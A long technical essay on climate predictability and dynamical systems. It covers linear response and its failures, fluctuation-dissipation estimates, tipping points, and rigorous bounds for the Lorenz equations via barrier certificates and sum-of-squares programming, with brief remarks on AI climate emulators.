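Forecasts for the next season or decade depend on both the present state and the forcing. The starting state of the air is useful for prediction for only a few weeks, but the ocean changes slowly. Lorenz pointed out that if one pattern of sea-surface temperature makes certain weather more likely, forecasters can predict average weather for as long as they can predict the pattern.

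Suppose a patch of ocean starts 0.5°C warmer than usual and loses this excess with a time constant of five years, while forcing warms it by 0.03°C a year. After about five and a half years, the warming from forcing equals what remains of the initial excess. *Two Limits of Initial-Value Decadal Predictability in a CGCM* (Branstator and Teng, 2010) measured this crossover in a climate model, using ensembles of 40 runs to compare how much information the starting state and the forcing each gave about the temperature of the upper 300 metres of ocean. The starting state gave more for about seven years, and after about a decade it gave none. These figures come from one model and differ between ocean regions.

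Slow oceans can make a year or a decade predictable from its starting state, but such a period is not a typical sample of the climate. Lorenz concluded that the more predictable a climate is from its starting state, the harder it is to predict its response to forcing, because a model must run until the starting state no longer matters before its averages show the effect of the forcing.

Seasonal forecasts also show a signal-to-noise paradox. For winter pressure patterns over the North Atlantic, the average of an ensemble predicts the real climate better than it predicts one of the ensemble's own members. It should predict the member at least as well. *Skillful long-range prediction of European and North American winters* (Scaife et al., 2014) reported a correlation of about 0.6 between the ensemble average and observed winters, so at least 36% of the observed variance was predictable. If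 the average of a large ensemble correlated at only 0.3 with single members, 9% of the variance in the model would be predictable.

The models seem to contain the right signal but make it too weak compared with the noise. Forecasters can compensate by averaging many runs and scaling up the average. The cause is unsettled. If the same fault weakens the response to greenhouse gases, it might help explain why models miss the observed strengthening of the North Atlantic jet.

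### When history matters again

So far, the same forcing has always led to the same long-run statistics. Lorenz called such a system transitive. He called a system intransitive if it has two or more possible climates under the same conditions, so that its history or chance decides which one it keeps. Experiments with rotating pans of heated water have produced both types. A minimal example is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + F .$$

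With F = 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1. If x starts at −1 and F rises slowly, the lower resting state disappears at F = 0.385 and x jumps to the upper one. When F is lowered back to zero, x settles at 1 instead of returning to −1. The present forcing alone therefore doesn't determine which state the system is in, and the system's behaviour before the jump gives a poor estimate of how it responds afterwards. Whether averages change smoothly with forcing is therefore a separate mathematical question.

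Lorenz also described almost intransitive systems, which stay in one regime for a long time and then switch without any change in forcing. He mentioned the conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are two such regimes. Short simulations or records of such a system can mislead, because a switch between regimes might look like an effect of sea-surface temperature or cancel a real one. In 1975, no detailed model was fast enough to run from a warm period into an ice age, and changing one uncertain constant in a simple model could add or remove a second climate.

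### AI emulators in a warmer ocean

Lorenz also warned that the rules in many simple climate models might fail in an ice age. These rules, such as a link between temperature and how much sunlight the Earth reflects, were fitted to observations, and all the standard weather observations came from a warm period. AI emulators, networks trained to imitate climate models or past weather, consist almost entirely of fitted rules.

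In *AI and climate modeling update* (November 2026), the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt reported early results from AIMIP, a project that compares AI emulators of the atmosphere trained on the ERA5 weather record. The emulators did well at the short-term forecasts they were designed for, but gave very different and mostly unreliable responses when the testers warmed the whole ocean uniformly. Schmidt added that many AI models that perform well on familiar data fail to conserve energy when a forcing changes.

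He attributes this to the networks learning correlations and predicting as if these will persist. In the weather record, today's air temperature is usually a good guide to tomorrow's. As long as air and ocean stay nearly in balance, a network can predict well by copying today's air temperature, without learning that the ocean warms the air. The difference shows only when the ocean suddenly warms and a physics-based model warms the air in response, while the emulator tends to keep the air temperature as it was.

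Results presented at a workshop in Seattle suggest a way to stop emulators from relying on copying the previous state. Researchers could run physics-based models with irregular, nearly random ocean temperatures and train the emulators on the output. Such ocean patterns would never occur in nature, and modelling groups would have to run their models very differently from how they do now.

AIMIP has so far tested only emulators trained on ERA5, so its results may not apply to networks trained on simulations of warmer climates. Researchers can check those networks by running the original physics-based model under the same forcing and comparing the results. According to Gavin Schmidt, no emulator yet has a climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide, so none can predict the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, the problem Lorenz used to define prediction of the second kind.

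## When long-run averages respond smoothly to a change

Dividing a climate model's warming by its forcing, as Hausfather and colleagues did, makes sense only if temperature responds roughly in proportion to the forcing. A chaotic system may not respond this way. Raising the heating parameter r in Lorenz's equations from 28 to 28.1 soon makes every trajectory completely different. The long-run average of Z might still change by a tenth as much as it would if r rose to 29, or it might change erratically.

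Let ⟨A⟩ be the long-run average of an observable A, and let ε be the size of a small change to the system's rule. The system has linear response if ⟨A⟩ has a derivative with respect to ε, so that

$$\langle A\rangle_\varepsilon \approx \langle A\rangle_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{d\langle A\rangle}{d\varepsilon}.$$

### Adding up the effects of past pushes

Suppose the rule f moves the state x to f(x) at each step, and the change then pushes the result by εX, where X can differ from state to state. Ruelle (2009), in *A review of linear response theory for general differentiable dynamical systems*, gives the derivative as

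$$\frac{d\langle A\rangle}{d\varepsilon}=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\big\langle X(x)\cdot\nabla\big[A(f^n(x))\big]\big\rangle .$$

Here fⁿ(x) is the state n steps after x, and the gradient measures how strongly A at that time depends on a small change in x. Multiplying it by X gives the effect on A of a push n steps earlier. The angle brackets average this effect over the invariant measure. The sum runs over all n because the system is pushed at every step.

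The sum can converge even though, in a chaotic system, the effect of one push on one trajectory grows exponentially with n. A push in a direction where differences shrink dies away by itself. A push in a stretching direction grows, but it raises A for some starting states and lowers it for others close by. As n increases, these opposite effects alternate over ever shorter distances and cancel more completely in the average. The sum converges if they cancel fast enough.

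The doubling rule, with the whole-number part dropped, makes this concrete. After each step, shift the result y by ε sin(2πy). Without the shift, a typical trajectory spends equal time in every part of the interval, and the average of cos(2πx) is 0. With it, the nth term of Ruelle's formula is

$$\int_0^1 \sin(2\pi x)\,\frac{d}{dx}\cos(2\pi\,2^n x)\,dx=-2\pi\,2^n\int_0^1\sin(2\pi x)\sin(2\pi\,2^n x)\,dx .$$

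For n = 0, the integral on the right is 1/2 and the term is −π. For every later n, the two sine waves have different frequencies and their product averages to zero, so the term is zero however large the factor 2ⁿ becomes. The derivative is therefore −π, and a shift with ε = 0.01 should move the average to about −0.031. The exact value is −0.0295, because the next term in the expansion, 2π²ε², is not quite negligible. With ε = 0.001, the discrepancy falls from 6% to 0.6%.

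Individual trajectories remain as unstable as before. With ε = 0.01, each step multiplies the distance between two close trajectories by between 1.87 and 2.13. Two trajectories that start from the same number, one following the original rule and the other the altered rule, lose all resemblance after six or seven steps, but their long-run averages differ by only 0.03.

Gottwald, Wormell and Wouters checked this example in *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (2016) by approximating the invariant measure with 100 trigonometric functions. For small ε, the true averages were indistinguishable from the straight line with slope −π. Sampling the terms of Ruelle's formula directly would work badly. The n = 20 term has a true value of zero, but its average over a million random starting numbers would typically be off by about 3,300.

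### Where proofs exist and where smoothness fails

Baladi's *Linear response, or else* (2014) proves linear response for smooth rules that stretch distances everywhere on a circle, including the doubling example. Ruelle had proved it in 1997 for uniformly hyperbolic systems, in which every direction steadily stretches or steadily shrinks. A small change to such a system leaves its structure intact, and each old trajectory has a close counterpart in the new system. Ruelle's *Smooth dynamics and new theoretical ideas in nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* calls the proven case exceptional. He cited numerical studies that suggest linear response for Lorenz's three equations, but wrote in 2009 that a mathematical study was still needed.

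The best-understood example of long-run averages failing to respond smoothly is the logistic family, x → ax(1 − x). The rule is chaotic for many values of a, but each of these has other values arbitrarily close to it for which x settles into a repeating cycle. The averages do not vary smoothly with a even when the comparison is limited to values for which the rule is chaotic.

The problem comes from the curve's flat top at x = 1/2. Numbers near 1/2 all land just below the maximum, which creates a spike in the probability density there. Each later step carries a copy of this spike elsewhere. If the rule stretches distances by an average factor α per step, the nth spike has a height proportional to α^(−n/2), but its position shifts at a rate proportional to αⁿ as a changes. The product of height and rate grows as α^(n/2), so the effects of successive spikes do not add up to a finite derivative.

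In *Whitney-Holder continuity of the SRB measure for transversal families* (2013), Baladi, Benedicks and Schnellmann showed that for certain chaotic values a₀, there are other chaotic values a approaching a₀ for which the average of some smooth observable changes in proportion to √|a − a₀|. If the constant of proportionality is 1, changing a by 10⁻⁶ moves the average by 10⁻³, a thousand times the change in a. Changing a by 10⁻¹⁰ moves the average by 10⁻⁵, which is 100,000 times the change in a. They also proved that for almost all chaotic a₀, the change in the average is not much larger than this square root when a₀ is compared with suitable nearby values. A tiny change in a therefore still has a small effect, but we can't predict that effect by scaling down the effect of a larger change in proportion.

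Long-run averages can also fail to respond smoothly when a rule stretches distances by the same factor everywhere except at a sharp corner. Tent-shaped rules, such as less steep versions of the one Lorenz used for successive peaks, stretch distances this way. For some of them, Baladi reports that changing the slope by t moves an average by at least a constant times t ln(1/t). The ratio of effect to change again grows without limit as t shrinks, though much more slowly.

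### Why large systems may respond more smoothly

Ruelle noted in *Differentiation of SRB states for hyperbolic flows* that experiments often find linear response in large systems, even though typical mathematical systems depend very irregularly on their parameters. Many scientists explain this with the chaotic hypothesis of Gallavotti and Cohen, which holds that a large chaotic system behaves for practical purposes as if it were uniformly hyperbolic.

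Gottwald and colleagues object that the hypothesis concerns a system at one parameter value. Even if the system resembles some uniformly hyperbolic system at each value, those hyperbolic systems might not change smoothly as the parameter changes. The objection seems to show that linear response doesn't follow from the hypothesis, though it could still hold for another reason.

Noise is a more promising reason to expect a smooth response. Ruelle expected random disturbances to mask the narrow, fast-moving spikes, and mathematicians have proved linear response for broad classes of systems with noise. Weather constantly disturbs large-scale climate variables in irregular ways, which might have the same effect.

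Wormell and Gottwald (2018), in *On the validity of linear response theory in high-dimensional deterministic dynamical systems*, asked whether a deterministic system can generate its own noise. They drove one logistic unit with the combined output of many others, each with its own parameter drawn from a bell-shaped distribution between 3.8 and 3.9. None of the units has linear response by itself. A statistical test firmly rejected linear response with 16 driving units (p ≈ 10⁻⁵), but with 1,024 the results were consistent with it (p = 0.27).

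With 16 driving units, the driven unit's distribution already looked almost identical to its distribution under true random noise. So two systems can have nearly the same statistics under normal conditions but respond differently to the same change. The AI emulators that reproduced recent weather but responded unreliably to a warmer ocean had a similar problem.

Noise alone was not enough. If all the driving units have the same parameter, their combined output still looks random, but linear response fails. To see why variety helps, let Φ(a) be the average output of a unit with parameter a, which is a jagged function, and let ν(a) be the share of units with that parameter. Raising every parameter by ε changes the overall average to

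$$\int \Phi(a+\varepsilon)\,\nu(a)\,da=\int\Phi(a)\,\nu(a-\varepsilon)\,da,$$

and its derivative at ε = 0 is −∫Φ(a)ν′(a)da. The derivative applies to the smooth function ν, so the jaggedness of Φ no longer matters.

Wormell and Gottwald (2019), in *Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems*, then studied averages over many units, including units that influence one another through their common average. The table gives their results, where "in practice" means that any failure is too small to detect.

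| Units on their own | Separate units, large number | Separate units, infinite number | Coupled units, large number | Coupled units, infinite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear response | yes | yes | yes | depends on how the average behaves |
| No linear response, smoothly varied parameters | in practice | yes | in practice | depends on how the average behaves |
| No linear response, only three parameter values | no | no | in practice | no |

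When M units are coupled, their average fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√M, and these fluctuations act on every unit as noise. This noise can produce linear response even when the units have only three different parameter values. But it weakens as the system grows, becoming ten times smaller with a hundred times as many units.

In their most surprising counterexample, each unit has linear response on its own, but coupling the units makes their average chaotic, and in the limit of infinitely many units this average does not have linear response. As the number of units increases, abrupt changes in behaviour occur at ever more closely spaced parameter values. A large system can therefore respond less smoothly than its parts. In these models the same average affects every unit, whereas air mostly affects the air next to it, so the results do not show whether the atmosphere has linear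 response.

### How a short record hides a failure

Observed averages may seem to respond smoothly to a change only because the record is short. Gottwald and colleagues ran the logistic rule at 20 values of the parameter a near 3.8, with relative differences of about 10⁻⁶ between neighbouring values. A straight line fitted the averages of x acceptably with 100,000 observations at each value (p = 0.148), but was decisively rejected with a million (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). Reliably detecting the departure from a straight line took about 600,000 observations, and smaller changes in a would have required even more.

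The choice of observable also made a large difference. With an observable concentrated around the eleventh spike instead of x, 30,000 observations were enough. However, choosing that observable required knowing where the spike was and how far it would move. Nobody has such knowledge of the climate. Collecting 600,000 daily observations would take more than 1,600 years.

An undetected failure of linear response does little harm to someone who needs only the same average, over the same range of changes and to the same accuracy, as in the test. It becomes a problem if they extrapolate to a different change or use the result to predict a narrowly defined event. For simulations, Gottwald and colleagues suggest repeating the test with longer and longer runs. If the test rejects a straight line in a steadily growing share of them, linear response has probably failed.

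### Estimating a response from natural fluctuations

In 1975 the atmospheric scientist Cecil Leith proposed predicting the climate's response to forcing from its natural fluctuations. The idea relies on the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. If the invariant measure has a smooth density ρ that is nowhere zero, integrating Ruelle's formula by parts gives

$$\frac{d\langle A\rangle}{d\varepsilon}=-\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\left\langle\frac{\nabla\!\cdot(\rho X)}{\rho}(x)\;A(f^n(x))\right\rangle .$$

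The terms no longer contain the exponentially growing gradient. Each is a correlation between the present state and the value of A after n steps, which a researcher can estimate from a long record without disturbing the system. In the doubling example, a million samples now give the n = 20 term to within about 0.003.

The formula becomes very simple for a normally distributed variable x and a constant push. If C(n) is the covariance between values of x that are n steps apart, then

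$$\frac{d\langle x\rangle}{d\varepsilon}=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{C(n)}{C(0)} .$$

A system that recovers slowly from its own fluctuations also responds strongly to outside forcing. Suppose an ocean temperature anomaly keeps 90% of its size from one month to the next. A constant push of 0.01°C a month eventually warms the water by 0.1°C, because what remains of all the pushes adds up to 0.01°C × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1°C.

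The theorem has a serious limitation in systems with friction, because their attractors have no volume and so the density ρ does not exist. Ruelle explains that a push can move the state off the attractor in a direction that natural fluctuations never take. A record of the undisturbed system then contains no information about the effect of that push.

Researchers can smooth the recorded distribution to get a usable density, but the result may depend on the smoothing. When Gottwald and colleagues applied this method to the logistic family, the estimated slope varied strongly with the amount of smoothing and the value of a, and matched the true response poorly. The method worked for a close relative of the doubling rule, which has linear response, and the error shrank with the square of the smoothing width. Climate scientists often assume a normal distribution instead. Gottwald and colleagues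 consider this reasonable for some large-scale quantities, but not for those linked to systems that switch between two states, such as El Niño.

### Tests in climate models and new methods

A climate modeller can also measure the response directly. Lucarini, Ragone and Lunkeit (2015), in *Predicting Climate Change using Response Theory*, used test runs of a simplified climate model to predict its average response to rising carbon dioxide at any later time. If the response is linear, the temperature change under any forcing F is

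$$\Delta T(t)=\int_0^t G(t-s)\,F(s)\,ds ,$$

where G(t − s) is the effect at time t of a brief unit of forcing at time s. A modeller can switch on a constant forcing, record the average warming over many runs, and obtain G from how fast that warming grows. Suppose the model eventually warms by 3°C and approaches this level with a time constant of ten years. If the forcing instead rises steadily to the same level over 70 years, the formula predicts a warming of 2.6°C by year 70 without another run.

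Lucarini and colleagues examined global surface temperature, yearly precipitation and the spatial patterns of both, and concluded that response theory is an effective way to study climate change. *Predictors and Predictands of Linear Response in Spatially Extended Systems* (2020) cites later work by Lembo, Lucarini and Ragone that applied response theory to a coupled climate model. Such tests can show whether a model responds linearly, but the real climate may respond differently. A single function G also misses effects that depend on how much warming has already occurred, such as the loss of ice that reflects sunlight.

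Recent work uses neural networks to apply the fluctuation-dissipation theorem without assuming a normal distribution. The formula needs ∇ln ρ, known as the score, which points towards more probable states. With many variables, estimating ρ itself is hopeless, but a generative network can learn the score from examples. Researchers add random noise of size s to recorded states and train the network to remove it. The best guess at the original state is

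$$\tilde{x}+s^2\,\nabla\ln\rho_s(\tilde{x}),$$

where x̃ is the noisy state and ρ_s is the density blurred by the noise. Dividing the network's correction by s² therefore gives the score of the blurred density. Giorgini, Falasca and Souza (2025), in *Predicting Forced Responses of Probability Distributions via the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem*, combine the theorem with generative modelling to predict how a whole distribution shifts, and not just its average.

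*Statistical Parameter Calibration via the Generalized Fluctuation Dissipation Theorem and Generative Modeling* (2025) uses the same combination to tune models. Once modellers know how each average responds to each parameter, they can solve for the parameter changes that would bring the averages closer to observations. *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling* (2026) addresses how to check whether simplified models respond correctly. As the 16-unit experiment showed, a model that matches normal statistics may still respond incorrectly.

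Estimating the response from a learned score still requires the system to have linear response. The added noise blurs the density much as smoothing does, so in a system like the logistic family, the estimated response may depend on how much noise the researchers chose. The network also cannot learn about pushes into states missing from the record.

### Near a tipping point

Gottwald and colleagues share the common view that large systems with many time scales have linear response for large-scale observables, but they exclude systems close to a critical point. The two-state equation dx/dt = x − x³ + F illustrates the reason. At a resting state, x − x³ + F = 0. Differentiating with respect to F gives

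$$\frac{dx}{dF}=\frac{1}{3x^2-1}.$$

At F = 0, the lower state is x = −1 and the response is 0.5, so a linear forecast is x ≈ −1 + 0.5F. The table compares this forecast with the state the system reaches when F rises slowly.

| F | Linear forecast of x | Actual x | Response dx/dF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | −0.79 | 1.2 |
| 0.38 | −0.81 | −0.63 | 5.3 |
| 0.39 | −0.81 | 1.16 | 0.33 |

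The response grows without limit as F approaches 0.385, where the lower state disappears. The expression 3x² − 1 is also the rate at which the system recovers from a small disturbance, so recovery takes about ten times as long at F = 0.38 as at F = 0. Applying the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to these slower fluctuations would correctly give a larger response.

Even a correct slope fails to predict the jump. At F = 0.38, the slope implies that raising F by another 0.01 moves x from −0.63 to about −0.58, but x jumps to 1.16. A record of small fluctuations around the lower state does not show where the upper state lies. Whether or not the response is smooth, the equation keeps x between −1 and 1.2 if x starts in that range and F stays between 0 and 0.4.

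## Bounds that hold for all time

The two-state equation stays within fixed limits but is not chaotic. Chaotic systems can have exact limits too. A short calculation shows that every trajectory of Lorenz's three equations eventually enters the same ball and stays there.

### A ball that traps every trajectory

Let W be the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38):

$$W = X^2 + Y^2 + (Z-38)^2 .$$

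Differentiating W and substituting Lorenz's equations gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 20X(Y-X) + 2Y(28X-Y-XZ) + 2(Z-38)\left(XY-\tfrac{8}{3}Z\right) = -20X^2-2Y^2-\tfrac{16}{3}Z^2+\tfrac{608}{3}Z .$$

The XYZ terms cancel for any centre, and the XY terms cancel because 38 is the sum of r = 28 and σ = 10. Now add 2W to both sides:

$$\frac{dW}{dt}+2W = -18X^2-\tfrac{10}{3}Z^2+\tfrac{152}{3}Z+2888 \;\le\; 3081 .$$

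The term in X is never positive, and the two terms in Z add up to at most 192.5, at Z = 7.6. So dW/dt ≤ −2W + 3081, which means that

$$W(t)\le 1540.5+\big(W(0)-1540.5\big)e^{-2t}.$$

The square root of 1540.5 is about 39.2, so every trajectory ends up within about 39.2 units of (0, 0, 38). A trajectory that starts 1,000 units from that point is within 40 units of it after 4.9 time units and stays there. A forecast with a starting error of 0.001 becomes useless after about 7.6 time units, but Z will still be between −2 and 78 a million time units later.

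A ball of radius slightly larger than 39.2 is an absorbing set, a bounded region that every trajectory enters and never leaves. The proof works because the nonlinear terms only move energy between Y and Z, while friction and heat loss remove it. Similarly, the nonlinear term in the equations for a fluid passes energy between eddies without creating any.

### Four kinds of guarantee

If a state x changes at the rate f(x), any smooth function V of the state changes along a trajectory at the rate f·∇V. We can calculate this rate at each state without knowing the trajectory, so an inequality that holds at every state holds along every trajectory. The table lists four guarantees of this type.

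| Function | Required condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | V = 0 at a resting state; elsewhere V > 0 and f·∇V < 0 | bounded trajectories approach the resting state |
| Function for an absorbing set | f·∇V ≤ −aV + c, with a > 0 | V eventually falls below any level above c/a |
| Conserved quantity | f·∇V = 0 | V keeps its starting value |
| Barrier certificate | B ≤ 0 at every allowed start, B > 0 in the unsafe region, f·∇B < 0 wherever B = 0 | no trajectory reaches the unsafe region |

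A Lyapunov function rules out chaos altogether. When r is below 1, V = X²/10 + Y² + Z² is one for Lorenz's equations, because

$$f\cdot\nabla V \le -(1-r)(X^2+Y^2)-\tfrac{16}{3}Z^2 .$$

The fluid therefore always comes to rest when the heating is this weak. A chaotic system can still have conserved quantities. On the frictionless pinball board, nobody can predict the ball's position after twelve bounces, but its speed never changes.

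In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) introduced barrier certificates to prove safety without calculating which states a system can reach. Suppose the Lorenz system starts within 40 units of (0, 0, 38), and Z above 80 is unsafe. If W is the squared distance from that point, then B = W − 1600 is a barrier certificate. B is at most zero at the start and at least 164 in the unsafe region. Wherever B = 0, B is falling at a rate of at least 119, so it can never become positive and Z can never exceed 80.

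The original theorem requires only that f·∇B ≤ 0 where B = 0, which is slightly weaker than the condition in the table and does not guarantee safety. Take a single variable with dx/dt = 1 that starts at −1, and let x = 1 be unsafe. The function B = x³ changes at the rate 3x², which is zero where B = 0, so it meets all the theorem's conditions, but x still reaches 1 after two time units. Requiring B to fall strictly where B = 0 fixes this. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter version that fixes it, in which B may not rise anywhere.

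They also cover hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a computer-controlled machine. Each mode of operation has its own function B, and a switch must not take the system from a state where the old mode's B is negative or zero to one where the new mode's B is positive.

### Bounding an average without finding the trajectory

Long-run averages can have much tighter bounds than individual states. If a trajectory stays in a bounded region, V stays bounded too, and its average rate of change over a time T is

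$$\frac{V(x(T))-V(x(0))}{T}\;\to\;0 .$$

Adding f·∇V to an observable g therefore leaves its long-run average ⟨g⟩ unchanged. If g + f·∇V ≤ U at every state, then ⟨g⟩ ≤ U, even if g often exceeds U.

For Lorenz's equations, with b = 8/3, three choices of V give three balance identities:

$$V=Z:\ \langle XY\rangle=b\langle Z\rangle,\qquad V=\tfrac12X^2:\ \langle X^2\rangle=\langle XY\rangle,\qquad V=\tfrac12(Y^2+Z^2):\ \langle Y^2\rangle=r\langle XY\rangle-b\langle Z^2\rangle .$$

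The average of a square cannot be negative, so

$$0\le\langle (X-Y)^2\rangle=\langle X^2\rangle-2\langle XY\rangle+\langle Y^2\rangle=b\big[(r-1)\langle Z\rangle-\langle Z^2\rangle\big].$$

Hence ⟨Z²⟩ ≤ (r − 1)⟨Z⟩. But ⟨Z²⟩ is at least ⟨Z⟩², because the variance of Z cannot be negative. Combining the two gives ⟨Z⟩² ≤ (r − 1)⟨Z⟩, and since the first two identities show that ⟨Z⟩ is not negative,

$$\langle Z\rangle\le r-1=27 .$$

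Goluskin (2016), in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, credits this bound to Willem Malkus and compares it with a simulation of 10 million time units, in which the trajectory made more than 13 million turns. The simulated average was 23.55, so the bound is about 15% above the average for a typical trajectory. A smaller bound would not hold for every trajectory, because Z stays at 27 forever if the system starts exactly at one of the two steady circulations.

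The proof covers every r above 1, whereas a simulation gives the average for only one value. Even if the average of Z responded erratically to stronger heating, it could never exceed r − 1. The proof also bounds the heat the model fluid can carry, which is measured by ⟨XY⟩. This average equals b⟨Z⟩, so it is at most 72. *Maximal Stochastic Transport in the Lorenz Equations* (2015) cites a result by Souza and Doering that varying the forcing over time can only reduce this maximum.

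*Bounding extreme events in nonlinear dynamics using convex optimization* (2019) uses a similar argument to limit the peaks of a quantity g. If V is at least as large as g everywhere and never increases along a trajectory, g can never exceed the starting value of V there.

### Letting a computer search for V

Finding a good V by hand soon becomes impractical. Goluskin traces the computer search for such bounds to a 2014 review by Chernyshenko, Goulart and co-authors. The computer looks for the V that makes U as small as possible while

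$$S(x)=U-g(x)-f(x)\cdot\nabla V(x)$$

stays nonnegative at every state. Even if f, g and V are polynomials, checking this can be extremely hard. As *Sum-of-Squares approach to feedback control of laminar wake flows* (2016) explains, deciding whether a general polynomial in several variables is nonnegative is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Sum-of-squares programming replaces this condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. S must be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which obviously makes it nonnegative. To test for this, the computer lists products of the variables in a vector m and writes

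$$S=m^{\mathsf T}Qm .$$

S is a sum of squares exactly when this equation holds for some positive semidefinite matrix Q, meaning one with no negative eigenvalues. For example, (X − Y)² corresponds to m = (X, Y) and a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The unknown coefficients of V enter the equation linearly, so finding V and Q together is a semidefinite program, for which efficient solvers exist.

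To bound ⟨Z²⟩, Goluskin gives the computer the form V = c₁Z + c₂X² + c₃(Y² + Z² − 2rZ). The solution is c₁ = 2/b, c₂ = 1/(10b) and c₃ = 1/b, for which

$$(r-1)^2-Z^2-f\cdot\nabla V=\big[Z-(r-1)\big]^2+\frac{2}{b}(X-Y)^2 .$$

Both terms on the right are squares, so ⟨Z²⟩ ≤ (r − 1)² = 729. Anyone can check this proof by multiplying out the terms, without trusting the program that found it.

Not every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares. Theodore Motzkin's 1967 example, with one variable set to 1, is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. It is never negative because the mean of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least the cube root of their product, x²y². But it cannot be written as a sum of squares of polynomials, so requiring a sum of squares can exclude a valid V.

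Tobasco, Goluskin and Doering (2017), in *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems*, proved that for trajectories in a bounded region, V can be chosen to bring the bound as close as desired to the highest time average of any trajectory. The theorem allows any smooth V for which S is nonnegative, and doesn't guarantee that a sum-of-squares search will find one that gives a bound this close.

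In practice, the search worked very well for the Lorenz system. The table lists some of Goluskin's results, converted to the original units, and the bound for Z⁴ from Tobasco and colleagues.

| Observable | Average on a chaotic trajectory | Highest average found on any trajectory | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 23.55 | 27 | 27 |
| Y² | 81.2 | 83.68 | 83.71 |
| Z³ | 18,446 | 19,683 | 19,683 |
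| Y⁴ | 18,790 | 21,493 | 21,691 |
| Z⁴ | 579,300 | 592,827.338 | 592,827.344 |

For Z⁴, a V of degree 4 gave a bound 7% above the highest known average, and a V of degree 12 matched that average to seven digits. V can also be used to locate trajectories with high averages. Using a V of degree 10, Tobasco and colleagues computed a region where any trajectory with the maximum average of Z⁴ must spend at least 99.97% of its time. The region closely surrounds the shortest repeating orbit.

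Not all of these figures are strictly proven. Solvers round their numbers and may return a matrix Q that slightly violates the conditions. Goluskin either solved the problem exactly, as for Z³, or used interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors. For V of degree 6 and above, the software that set up the problem still introduced small rounding errors that he did not control. His verified bound on Y² rose slightly between degrees 8 and 10 because of numerical difficulties, although allowing a higher degree should never worsen a bound.

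### Fluids and learned certificates

Goluskin's bounds took seconds to minutes on a single processor, but the cost rises steeply with the number of variables. If S has degree d in n variables, the vector m generally needs

$$\binom{n+d/2}{d/2}$$

entries. With Lorenz's three variables and degree 10, that is 56. A hundred variables need 5,151 entries even at degree 4, and a thousand need about half a million, so the matrix Q alone would fill a terabyte. Prajna and Jadbabaie note that the cost of finding a barrier certificate is polynomial in the number of variables when the degrees are fixed. That is true, but at degree 4, ten times as many variables mean about 10,000 times as many matrix entries. For the 790 billion numbers in the 1.25 km climate model, m would have about 3 × 10²³ entries.

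Researchers therefore apply the method to much smaller models of fluids. *Finding extremal periodic orbits with polynomial optimisation* (2019) uses nine variables to describe a shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. In *Global Stability Analysis of Fluid Flows using Sum-of-Squares* (2011), Goulart and Chernyshenko instead kept a few large-scale patterns of motion as separate variables and represented everything else by one variable, its overall size. They used inequalities to limit how strongly the rest of the flow can affect those patterns, so their result applies to the full fluid equations. According to *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019), this raised the Reynolds number below which turbulence provably cannot occur. The guarantee is for calm flows, so it does not cover the atmosphere, which is strongly turbulent.

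Searching only among polynomials with a special structure can reduce the computation needed. Naskar and Singh (2026), in *Convexity and SOS-Convexity of Sum of Separable and Biquadratic Quartic Polynomials*, study a class of degree-4 polynomials that can be optimised faster than general sum-of-squares methods allow. They include an application to fluid dynamics. The variables in these polynomials fall into two groups, and the paper examines when the polynomials are convex, meaning that they curve upward in every direction. If one group has only two variables, every convex polynomial in the class passes the sum-of-squares test for convexity. Naskar and Singh also found a convex polynomial with three variables in each group that fails the test.

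Another approach is to let a neural network guess the certificate. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, fine-tuned a large language model to read a system's equations and propose a formula for B. A sum-of-squares program then looks for a polynomial λ that satisfies

$$f\cdot\nabla B-\lambda B<0 .$$

Searching for B and λ together is NP-hard because the condition contains their product. Once the network outputs B, the search for λ is a semidefinite program. A wrong guess for B fails the check and only wastes time. Ren and Zhao report that their method is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical methods and also outperforms a specialised neural network.

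Their training examples are a poor preparation for chaos, however. To get systems with known answers, they chose B first and constructed equations of the form

$$f=-\nabla B+A\,\nabla B ,$$

where A is an antisymmetric matrix, so its term moves the state sideways without changing B. B then falls at the rate |∇B|² until the system comes to rest. A chaotic trajectory must keep returning close to earlier states, which is impossible if B keeps falling, so none of these training systems is chaotic. Ren and Zhao also create further examples by rescaling, reflecting and shifting the variables, but this cannot introduce chaos.

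### Loose bounds, wrong equations and unlimited disturbances

A valid bound may still be too loose to rule out harm. The ball around (0, 0, 38) allows Z to reach 77, but computed trajectories on the attractor stay below about 50. If Z above 60 were dangerous, this ball could not show that the system is safe. Z⁴ is more than 60⁴ whenever Z exceeds 60, so the bound on ⟨Z⁴⟩ limits the time Z spends above 60 to at most 592,828/60⁴, or 4.6%, in the long run. That still permits a single dangerous excursion, or a long one near the start. Similarly, a limit on a fluid's total energy still allows much of that energy to gather in one storm.

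A bound on all trajectories can be loose partly because it must cover unstable resting states, which the smallest disturbance would end in reality. *Convex computation of maximal Lyapunov exponents* (2022) found that the largest Lyapunov exponent of any trajectory in the Lorenz system is 11.8, at the state of rest. Even the best possible bound for all trajectories is therefore thirteen times the exponent of a typical one. Goluskin tried to exclude the two steady circulations, which lie outside the attractor, but ran into numerical problems. He knew of no method for excluding unstable orbits within the attractor.

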